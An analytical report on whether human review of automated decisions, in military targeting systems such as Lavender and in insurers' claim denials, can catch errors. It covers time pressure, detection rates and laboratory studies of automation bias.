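# Human review of fast automated decisions in military targeting and insurance claims

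## What human review of an automated decision is meant to do

Human review of an automated decision means that a person approves or rejects the software's selection before it takes effect. Armies use it when a program proposes people or places to bomb, and health insurers use it when a program proposes claims to refuse. Two reported figures made the subject widely known. In *Lavender*, which revealed the Israeli targeting program of that name, Abraham (2024) quoted an intelligence officer who spent about 20 seconds on each person the program had marked in Gaza. The American investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied through an automated system.

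A short check can be good enough. Anyone can confirm in two seconds that a form is signed. Whether 20 seconds is enough depends on which errors the person has to find and what the screen shows.

Human review is meant to catch mistakes and to make somebody answerable for the decision. To catch mistakes, many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect this doctor to examine the patient's records and apply medical expertise. The US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, spoke to answerability when he told senators in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions" (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, CNN, 2026). An approval can make somebody answerable without catching any mistakes. As Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told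 a congressional commission that September, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times, 2026).

### Terms

A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks options for a decision that a person formally makes. Its output on one case is called a flag, for example that a person is a target or that a claim should be denied. A reviewer must approve or reject the flag before it takes effect. Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time, skill and authority to reject a wrong flag, and uses them. Review is nominal, or rubber-stamping, when it meets a formal requirement but could not have caught an error.

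Older terms for human control come from the debate about robotic weapons, and Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) set out their usual wording. A weapon with a human in the loop uses force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop selects and strikes targets without human input. *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a Harvard Law School clinic, matched these terms to the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which calls the on-the-loop type a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system".

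Every decision-support system nominally has a human in the loop, because a person must approve what it recommends. This is also why such systems have attracted little regulation. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the Pentagon directive does not cover them, and blame a mistaken presumption that software which only recommends leaves human judgment intact. *Losing Humanity* had earlier counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was very limited. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who approves a flag but could not have caught an error is only nominally in the loop.

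Putting a person in the loop can also make things worse. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle of climb better than they can and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Review is worth having when the reviewer can see or know something that the software has missed, so its value depends heavily on what the reviewer is shown.

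### From sensor data to a strike

Before such software, the people who assembled a target were also the first to check it. *Targeting the Islamic State* (War on the Rocks, 2019) is an account by a US targeting officer whose task force carried out 60 deliberate strikes in ten months in Iraq. One bunker complex took several months, and the officer spent much of that time watching drone footage that at least two other people had already watched. The officer found this tedious and wrote the article to argue, reasonably, for automating it. But the repeated viewing meant that several people had looked at the raw material before anyone approved a strike.

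Armies publish little about how one target moves through the newer systems. The fullest step-by-step account, Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, is fictional but based on technologies it describes as in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. In the scenario, software compares satellite images and flags twelve sites of unusual activity, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. Other software tracks every phone that enters the site. One phone sends a text message, which the system intercepts and translates. The analyst on duty does not speak the dialect, the translator is unavailable, and the words "launching soon" set off an emergency protocol. The system then matches the phone to a 30-year-old man and retrieves his score for likely membership of the enemy force, which is seven out of ten and exactly meets the threshold.

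This is the first step that needs a person's approval. The analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the score using machine-translated social media posts, the man's contacts and calls, and camera sightings near an enemy base. The analyst looks at part of this material and confirms the score. A commander signs off on a system-generated report and sends a drone. The drone's software labels the people loading the trucks as military-aged males, and the analyst recommends a strike. Software has made the selection at each stage, and the people who approve it mostly see the software's summaries and labels.

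Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a more orderly version. In it, an analyst receives a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each, and asks the system for ways to strike the chosen target. The commander and a military lawyer then weigh the options. Both stories are illustrations, not evidence of how often the chain goes wrong. But software already selects possible targets. In a March 2026 video that Lyngaas describes, the Pentagon's chief AI officer showed how the Maven Smart System, made by the contractor Palantir, identifies them and moves them into a "workflow" for military leaders. People previously moved these detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

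### From a claim to a denial

At an American health insurer, staff usually enter a claim into the system, a nurse screens it, and a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, reviews whether the care is medically necessary. Cigna used a shorter process for a claim from Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician whose own doctor ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency in 2021. Cigna's software compared such tests with a list of the diagnoses for which the company would pay, and flagged mismatches for denial. According to former employees who spoke to ProPublica, medical directors then signed these denials in batches without seeing any patient records. Van Terheyden received a letter with a doctor's signature, which said that the test was not medically necessary. Cigna called the description of its process incorrect and declined to give details.

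Prior authorization, an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it, works differently. Software approves the simple requests by itself and sends the rest to a clinician. UnitedHealth, Cigna and Aetna all maintain that AI never denies care. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter, an executive at a company that handles billing for hospitals and doctors, agrees that this is technically true but says the technology determines "which cases enter the denial risk pathway". Her company's clients oppose insurers in these disputes. But whatever anyone's motives, the clinician sees the requests the software held back and no random sample of those it approved, and so cannot easily tell whether the software is sending the right requests for review.

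### Four reasons why review fails

Discussions of "rubber-stamping" often run together four separate faults, which call for different remedies.

Too little time is the most familiar obstacle to human review. The analyst in the Airwars story could have rejected the score and had more evidence available, but skipped part of it because the three minutes were running out.

Extra time does not help a reviewer who has too little information. A Cigna medical director who spent an hour on a batch of denials would still have had no patient record to read.

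A reviewer may also have no real power to refuse. Abraham's sources said that once the Israeli army had approved Lavender for general use, it essentially asked officers to treat the program's output as an order. An officer with doubts and a free afternoon would have had little use for either. (The army denies this account and maintains that an analyst independently examines every target.)

The remaining problem is misplaced trust, where the reviewer has the time, information and power to reject a flag but accepts it anyway. Only this problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. Reviewers with this bias can make commission errors, where they follow a machine's wrong advice, and omission errors, where they miss a problem because the machine did not report it.

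In a study Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, students performed simulated flight tasks with a monitoring aid that told them which buttons to press. They knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. The aid contradicted those instruments six times, and the students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Only one student never did so. Yet the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82 percent of its instructions were correct when 94 percent were. They may therefore have followed it more out of habit than trust. They also had to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target throughout, so divided attention may account for some of the errors.

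A reviewer who lacks time, information or power could not have caught the error, so their approval is nominal whatever their attitude to machines. Automation bias is different, because the reviewer could have caught the error but did not. Training people to be sceptical of software might help with automation bias, but it does not help a doctor who has no file to read.

In practice, the faults make one another worse. Human Rights Watch (2024), in a study of the Israeli military's digital tools, warned that people rely more on such systems under stress and under pressure to produce many targets quickly. A figure such as 20 seconds per target is therefore not enough to identify the cause.

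### How the two fields differ

An insurer can reverse a denial after it is issued. Van Terheyden appealed, and although a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, an outside doctor overturned it seven months after the test and Cigna paid. Nobody can appeal a strike, so military review is the last chance to prevent the harm. Insurance appeals help less with prior authorization, because the patient may have gone without the treatment by the time the denial is reversed.

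The two fields also differ in secrecy, though the difference is not clear-cut. Insurers do not volunteer their records, and Sutter complains that they treat their screening criteria as proprietary. But the records exist, and reporters obtained Cigna's, which listed how many cases each medical director had handled. In the military, it is often unclear whether comparable records exist. When pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the US government replied that it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Hehir (2026) in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. Military Times reported that by mid-September 2026 the Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike that killed at least 168 people at a school in Minab, Iran, that February.

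A commander can argue that a slow decision lets a target escape or exposes soldiers to attack, and sometimes this is true. Cigna says it reviewed these claims after the patient had already received the service, so no emergency limited the time for reading a file. Cost limited it instead. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the bills in question. Fast denial saved the company money on both the review and the claim. Patients do gain from fast approvals, which is a reason to judge the speed of approvals and denials separately.

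The software also differs. Lavender uses machine learning to identify characteristics of known militants in surveillance data and score other residents of Gaza by how closely they match. Officers set the score above which a person becomes a target. The Israeli military describes Lavender only as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Cigna's system was a fixed list of tests and matching diagnoses. A reviewer who has the list can see exactly why a claim failed, and an error in the list will affect every patient with the same combination of test and diagnosis. With a machine-learned score, a reviewer may be unable to reconstruct the reason. This contrast is specific to these two systems, and it is fading because insurers have begun to adopt generative AI.

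### What the evidence can show

The most useful number would be the detection rate, the share of wrong flags that a reviewer rejects. Organisations more often have the agreement rate, the share of all flags that a reviewer approves, but a high rate could come from a careful reviewer of accurate software or a careless reviewer of any software. Error rates and reading times can be used to calculate the most a reviewer could catch, but not what anyone did catch. Experimenters can measure detection directly because they insert the errors themselves, though often with students and with no lives at stake. An accident inquiry can reconstruct a single failure in detail, but it leaves out the occasions when an operator prevented a disaster. Testimony can describe work that outsiders cannot observe, but it comes from small numbers of anonymous sources. *The Machine Did It Coldly* (McKernan and Davies,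 2024), the Guardian's report on Lavender, relies on the same six officers as Abraham's report, so the two do not corroborate each other. Internal records give times and counts for hundreds of thousands of claims but do not show which denials were wrong. Outcome data, such as the number of civilians killed, measure harm but seldom connect it to a particular flag. Appeals provide a second judgment, but only for people who appeal, and Cigna expected 5 percent of patients to do so. An audit of a random sample avoids that problem, provided that the auditor can see the file, which the original reviewer may never have opened.

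## How many errors a reviewer can catch in the time allowed

Suppose a program produces 1,000 flags and 100 of them are wrong. Without a reviewer, 10 percent of approvals would be wrong. A hasty reviewer who catches 10 wrong flags and rejects 9 correct ones approves 981, of which 90, or 9.2 percent, are wrong. A careful reviewer who catches 80 wrong flags and rejects 45 correct ones approves 875, of which 20, or 2.3 percent, are wrong.

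In general, let e be the share of flags that are wrong, d the detection rate, and f the share of correct flags that the reviewer rejects by mistake. The share of approvals that are wrong is then

e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the number of wrong flags the reviewer approves, and the denominator is the total number of flags the reviewer approves. The formula includes f because a reviewer could raise d to 100 percent by rejecting every flag. Each of the 45 correct flags that the careful reviewer rejected means that an insurer pays for care its policy does not cover, or that an enemy fighter gets away.

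### Time per flag

At 20 seconds each, 1,000 flags take 5.6 hours. At ten minutes each they take 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

How much the extra time buys depends on how hard the errors are to find. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on how much time AI saves, borrows a formula from search theory: d = 1 − exp(−t/k), where t is the time spent on a flag and k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If k is five minutes, a reviewer catches about 6 percent of errors in 20 seconds and 86 percent in ten minutes. If k is ten seconds, as it might be for a missing signature, 20 seconds are enough to catch the same 86 percent. The five minutes are Lijo's illustration, and real people search less steadily than the formula assumes. (The students in Skitka's flight simulator caught about 35 percent of the wrong instructions.)

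Software can increase the number of flags much faster than an employer can hire reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where mistakes are costly, writes the limit as V × L ≤ C, meaning that the number of outputs times the review time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Suppose the staff still has 167 hours but new software raises the number of flags from 1,000 to 30,000, leaving 20 seconds for each flag. If the detection rate falls from 80 to 10 percent as a result, the number of wrong flags approved rises from 20 to 2,700.

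The organisation might not notice, because it sees only the errors that its reviewers catch. Those also rise, from 80 to 300, so a manager who counted them could conclude that review had improved.

The staff could instead keep to ten minutes per flag and examine only 1,000 of the 30,000. If the other 29,000 take effect anyway, about 2,900 of them are wrong. If they have to wait for review, the organisation's output is no higher than before it bought the software. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), which concerns software agents, argues that under such conditions approval remains a formal requirement, but reviewers rely on proxy signals instead of understanding the decision.

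### Agreement and detection

A high agreement rate does not prove rubber-stamping, although critics often treat it as proof. If a system is right 99 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 99 percent of the time, just one percentage point below the 100 percent of someone who approves everything unread. A low agreement rate proves just as little, as the last row of this table shows for the original 1,000 flags.

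| Reviewer | Agreement rate | Detection rate | Wrong flags approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 100 | 10% |
| Hasty | 98.1% | 10% | 90 | 9.2% |
| Careful | 87.5% | 80% | 20 | 2.3% |
| Rejects one flag in eight at random | 87.5% | 12.5% | about 88 | 10% |

Official bodies also read too much into reviewers' agreement with automated tools. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), discusses a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers frequently followed its recommendation, and the EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias. It may have been, but officers would also have followed the tool frequently if it was usually right.

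Only the detection rate shows how well reviewers catch errors, and measuring it requires knowing which flags were wrong. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check whether a company meets the EU's rules on human oversight. An auditor can use a checklist, asking for instance whether the reviewers had training and whether there is a stop button. Or the auditor can observe whether reviewers detect wrong outputs. This second method is more informative but expensive, and sometimes nobody can say for certain what the right output was.

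An organization can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting cases whose answers are known. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that did not into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. An insurer could do the same with denials that a panel of doctors had judged wrong after reading the full files, though doctors will disagree about some of them. This is harder for an army, which may never learn whether a man it killed was a fighter.

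### What the reviewer can see

The search formula assumes that the material under review contains some sign of the error. If software has linked a phone to the wrong man, his score, contact list and map of movements all come from that phone, so they agree with one another. An analyst could study them for an hour without noticing the mistake. A camera image of somebody else carrying the phone would expose it in seconds.

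Multiplying the formula by v, the share of wrong flags that leave some trace in the material on the reviewer's screen, allows for this: d = v × [1 − exp(−t/k)]. If v is 20 percent, the reviewer will catch at most 20 of the 100 wrong flags, however much time is allowed.

Statisticians face the same problem when they combine medical tests. If two independent checks each mistake one civilian in ten for a fighter, both will make that mistake for only one civilian in a hundred. But if the second check uses the first one's data, it may misidentify all the same people, leaving the combined error rate at one in ten. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* therefore adds a covariance term to the product of the two rates, and warns that independence is hard to justify unless the tests have different biological bases. By that standard, a second officer looking at the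 same screen is a weak safeguard.

Insurers have an easier remedy than armies because the patient's record already exists, and the doctor who wrote it had examined the patient. A medical director who opens the record sees evidence that a list of tests and diagnoses leaves out, though less of it if the director reads only a software-written summary.

A reviewer who has information the machine lacks can be useful without being better than the machine overall. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) presents a statistical test of whether experts' judgments improve predictions when added to the information available to the algorithm. Its example is emergency doctors treating patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, for whom a standard risk score exists. The results support keeping experts involved even where an algorithm outperforms them.

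### Rare errors and reliable machines

People tend to miss rare errors even when the evidence is clearly visible. Psychologists study these misses with signal detection theory, which separates a person's sensitivity from their criterion. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell a wrong flag from a correct one, and the criterion is how much evidence they require before calling a flag wrong.

The best criterion depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. A reviewer should reject a flag when the evidence is more than

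[(1 − e) / e] × [cost of a wrongful rejection / cost of a wrongful approval]

times as likely to come from a wrong flag as from a correct one. With equal costs, this threshold is 1 when half the flags are wrong and 99 when 1 percent are. It is therefore sensible to doubt a reliable machine less. But if approving a wrong flag is 99 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the threshold returns to 1 and the reviewer should be as suspicious as before.

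People do not seem to make that correction well. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts laboratory searches by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Experts show this low-prevalence effect too. Six of the radiologists whom Evans and colleagues had tested later read the same 100 mammograms in one session, where half showed cancer. They missed 12 percent of the cancers, compared with 30 percent in the practice's daily work, and all six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed. The radiologists also knew that the later session was an experiment, though that would probably make them less careful, if anything.

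Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The average effect may be too high, because small studies reported the largest effects, a possible sign of publication bias. The effect was also weaker when people did not learn after each case whether they had been right, and reviewers of strikes and claims seldom get such feedback. Reviewing a claim file also differs from reading an X-ray, so although the direction of the effect probably carries over to such work, its size may not.

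More time may not help reviewers catch rare errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which forcing people to answer more slowly did not improve their detection of rare targets, although Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which a delay helped. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to drifting attention, which more time on each case would not obviously prevent.

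More accurate software can still reduce the number of wrong flags that take effect. If only 1 percent of 1,000 flags are wrong, at most ten wrong flags take effect even if the reviewer catches none of them, compared with 20 when a careful reviewer checks the less accurate system. This advantage disappears if the organisation uses the better software to produce many more flags.

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), about control rooms in process industries, points out that designers automate a task because the machine does it better, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Operators also stop monitoring equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention,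 but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a doctor can sign a batch of insurance denials without noticing what is in them.

Bainbridge also argued that when a computer works faster and weighs more factors than a person can, checking in real time whether it is following its rules correctly is an impossible task. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and if the designers installed the computer because human judgment was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgment should prevail.

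Bainbridge's argument applies unevenly to targeting and claims. The half-hour limit is for watching a quiet display, so it does not transfer directly to reviewers, who must act on every flag. A reviewer can also sometimes check a result without following the machine's reasoning, as when a doctor sees from a patient's record that a blood test was justified. An analyst who has only a machine-learned score and the data behind it is much closer to Bainbridge's operator.

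### When skipping the check pays

A reviewer may also have good reasons to stop checking. In Lijo's model, checking is worth the time only if the share of wrong flags exceeds k / (c − r), where c is the loss from an error that slips through and r is the time needed to fix one that the reviewer finds, all measured in minutes. If k is 5, r is 10 and c is 600, the threshold is 0.85 percent. With those values and 10 percent of flags wrong, the best plan is to spend about 12 minutes on each flag.

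If a missed error causes the reviewer only 40 minutes of trouble and somebody else bears the rest of the harm, the threshold rises to 16.7 percent and the reviewer does best by not checking at all. Minutes are an odd unit for measuring a death, but a reviewer would check almost every flag if they gave a civilian's life any very large value, and wouldn't if they answered only for a daily quota.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model of a worker who weighs their own effort against their own reward. The worker checks too little and the employer loses, even without bias or misplaced trust. A small difference in checking skill may also move a worker from careful verification to none. In the model, the employer wants the errors caught. An insurer that saves money on a wrong denial has less reason to want this, unless the patient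 appeals or a regulator intervenes.

The EDPS notes that operators may also hesitate to override a system because they fear the personal consequences if its recommendation later proves correct.

All these calculations depend on the error rate the reviewer expects from the software. In Lijo's example, someone who bears the full 600 minutes but thinks that 1 percent of flags are wrong, when 10 percent are, will check each for about 50 seconds instead of 12 minutes. Lijo tested this kind of mistake on AI reviewers, not people. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, the AI reviewers let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of documents, compared with none when given the true rate. An organisation can find out the true rate, but to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of flags are wrong, an auditor has to examine about 300 randomly chosen flags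 and find every one correct.

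## Laboratory evidence of automation bias and time pressure

Research on automation bias began in aviation in the 1990s, when airlines were giving computers more of the pilot's work. In a flight simulator experiment from that period, students using a monitoring aid followed about four out of six wrong instructions. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who had the aid with students who flew without it. Skitka's report to NASA gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

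Eighty undergraduates each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. While steering, they had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on the map or a gauge went into the red. There were 100 of these events in all. For half of the students, an automated aid announced the events and recommended a response, but it missed six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The other half had only the map and gauges.

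Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Both groups had the same map and gauges, so the aid itself must have made students less watchful. These misses were omission errors. The groups can't be compared on commission errors, because students without the aid received no wrong instructions to follow.

The students still did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 without it. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the unaided students did better, but in the NASA figures this is true only of the events that the aid got wrong. Students with the aid got about 11 more right among the 88 events that it handled correctly, and about six fewer among the other 12. If they had relied on a less accurate aid in the same way, it would have stopped improving their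 overall results once it got about one event in five wrong.

The students' overall score was better with the aid, so an employer who looked only at that score would be right to buy it. But the students did far better alone on the cases that the software got wrong, which are the cases a reviewer is there to catch. Students who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

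### Pilots and doctors

In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported an experiment with professional pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. The flights included a false warning of an engine fire. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. When the researchers went back over the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This is only a correlation, since careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. But a rule that a doctor or an officer must sign every decision imposes accountability from outside, which had no significant effect in this experiment.

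When the pilots explained their decisions, they also tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A reviewer who claims to have checked the evidence may therefore be sincere but mistaken, so a log of which files the reviewer opened is better evidence than the claim.

Most of the later experiments with professionals were in medicine. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed the research up to that time. Of the 74 studies that Goddard lists in a longer version, only four were good enough and similar enough to pool. In three of them, doctors read electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a wrong interpretation from a computer. In the fourth, staff looked for errors in computerised or handwritten drug orders. People with the faulty computer output made the wrong decision on 231 of 427 occasions,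 compared with 172 of 407 for people without it. The pooled increase in risk was 26 percent (95 percent confidence interval 11 to 44 percent).

The comparison group, which worked without computer advice, was wrong 42 percent of the time. Nearly four-fifths of the other group's errors would therefore probably have happened without automation bias. A stricter measure counts only the cases in which someone reaches the right answer alone and then abandons it after seeing wrong advice. Goddard calls this the clearest measure of automation bias, and studies that used it found rates of 6 to 11 percent.

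Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, found much larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

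| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still rated fewer than half of those images correctly. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* adds that the inexperienced readers were less confident in their ratings, which may be why they followed wrong suggestions so readily. The table includes no ratings made without suggestions, so some of the gap between right and wrong suggestions may come from right suggestions helping, and we can't tell how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have rated correctly alone.

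### Time pressure

Time pressure could make people accept more wrong advice, or make them less accurate with or without advice. Separating these effects requires an experiment that varies both the advice and the time allowed. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment with 28 pathology staff, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience.

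The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI program beside the images. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. A common DNA test needs at least 25 percent tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. They looked for cases in which a participant had been right without the AI but switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate.

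This happened in 19 of 280 assessments without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it, about 7 percent each. On this measure, the countdown did not make people accept more wrong advice, but with so few cases, the study could easily have missed a rise of three or four percentage points. The 280 assessments also include every image on which the AI was right, so the figure does not mean that participants resisted 93 percent of the wrong advice. Some of the 38 reversals may have been ordinary inconsistency, since nobody repeated the estimates without advice.

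Time pressure made people rely on the AI more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), an extended analysis of the same experiment, scored reliance from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

Rosbach and colleagues also conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. In the 19 hurried reversals, the final estimates missed the true value by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 in the 19 unhurried ones. But the errors varied so widely that a gap of this size could easily arise by chance, and the researchers did not test it statistically. The rise in reliance is better evidence because it is based on nearly all the assessments.

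Overall, participants working alone missed the true value by 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With AI help, they missed by 11.7 and 12.2 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The help may therefore have offset some of the accuracy lost to time pressure. Pathologists normally make these estimates at a glance, so ten seconds may not have hurried them much. The countdown also limited the time for each image, whereas a reviewer with a pile of cases to finish by evening can skim most of them to make time for a few.

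Other experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people predicting students' performance with AI help had more trouble moving away from the AI's suggestion when time was short. They also cite work in which people relied on automation less in time-critical tasks. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues report that planners of simulated missile strikes asked the automation for help more often as time ran out, but did not significantly change their strategy.

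Time pressure can even improve results. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes 2009 research by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid and did as well as it would have, or better.

That result is less reassuring for the review of flags than it sounds, because a hurried reviewer can make fewer mistakes overall and still approve more wrong flags. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 flags are wrong. An unhurried reviewer rejects 60 of the wrong flags and 90 of the correct ones, which makes 130 mistakes, including 40 wrong flags approved. A hurried reviewer mostly defers to the software and rejects 20 wrong flags and 10 correct ones. The total falls to 90 mistakes, but the number of wrong flags approved doubles to 80.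 If each approval is a strike or a denied treatment, the number of wrong flags approved matters more than the total number of mistakes.

The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than critics of fast review usually make. Time pressure often makes people rely more on advice, both good and bad. Whether it makes them accept a larger share of wrong advice seems to depend on the task, and the pathology experiment was too small to settle the question even for its own task.

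### Rejecting good advice

The people in Rice and Keller's research who ignored a reliable aid showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. A reviewer with this tendency rejects correct flags. Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias, but the same person can show both on different cases.

The pathologists came close to doing so. When the AI contradicted them, they mostly kept their estimates on the same side of the 25 percent line, whether it was right or wrong. In 560 assessments with AI help, they switched sides to agree with it only 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and creating one in 38. The AI's help made their estimates more accurate on average but slightly worsened their judgments about the 25 percent line, which decides whether the DNA test will work.

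Relying on advice can be rational. When advice is well-meant and independent, it is usually rational to move about halfway from one's own first estimate toward the adviser's, though people typically move only about 30 percent of the way. The pathologists came close to the rational standard, giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and their own 0.55. Rosbach and colleagues describe this as anchoring, which means being influenced too strongly by information one has just seen. Better evidence of anchoring than these weights is that the AI's estimate still influenced the pathologists when it was poor, though less strongly.

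Researchers can test which tendency does more harm overall by comparing a person working with software against the person alone and the software alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision with input from the software, much as a reviewer does.

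Combinations of people and software did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone in that experiment, the person or the software. The second comparison is a little harsh, because researchers can pick the better performer after seeing the results, while an organisation has to choose in advance and may not know which is better. On tasks where people chose between fixed options, as reviewers do when they approve or reject a flag, the combinations did worse than the better performer by 0.27 standard deviations.

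Much depended on which of the two was better to begin with. Where people were better than the software, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the software was better, adding a person made the result worse than the software's own by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used similar displays for different tasks:

| Task | Software alone | People alone | Together |
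|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the software. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little idea which of the software's answers to doubt, so their corrections are often mistakes. This is plausible, although the experiments did not test it directly. If so, a doctor with the patient's record is like the people looking at birds, and an analyst with only a score and a map of phone movements is closer to the people reading hotel reviews.

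Experience and confidence, as well as skill, are related to which way people err. In the pathology experiment, participants with more than 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower on the 0-to-1 reliance scale than those with fewer than five. People who were more confident when working alone also relied on the AI less, though this effect was small. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, perhaps because agreeing with it made them confident.

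The software's reliability also affects how people use it. Goddard's review describes complacency as a particular problem with aids that are highly but not perfectly reliable. It also cites an estimate that when an aid is right less than about 70 percent of the time, people either perform worse with it or stop using it.

The type of error also matters. Goddard mentions a study of computer-aided detection in which medical readers showed no automation bias, apparently because the computer's false alarms looked unlike human mistakes and so were easy to dismiss. More plausible errors should be harder to catch, such as when software wrongly marks a man as a militant because he shares a militant's contacts.

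### Experiments with newer AI

Neither experiment tested generative AI. The pathology experiment used an image detector, and the suggestions in the mammography experiment did not come from a real product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that generative AI could make automation bias more likely, because its fluent and assured language may convey more confidence than the answer deserves. None of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

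*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. The trial repeats the older finding with current technology, but it does not show that a fluent wrong answer is more dangerous than a wrong score on its own.

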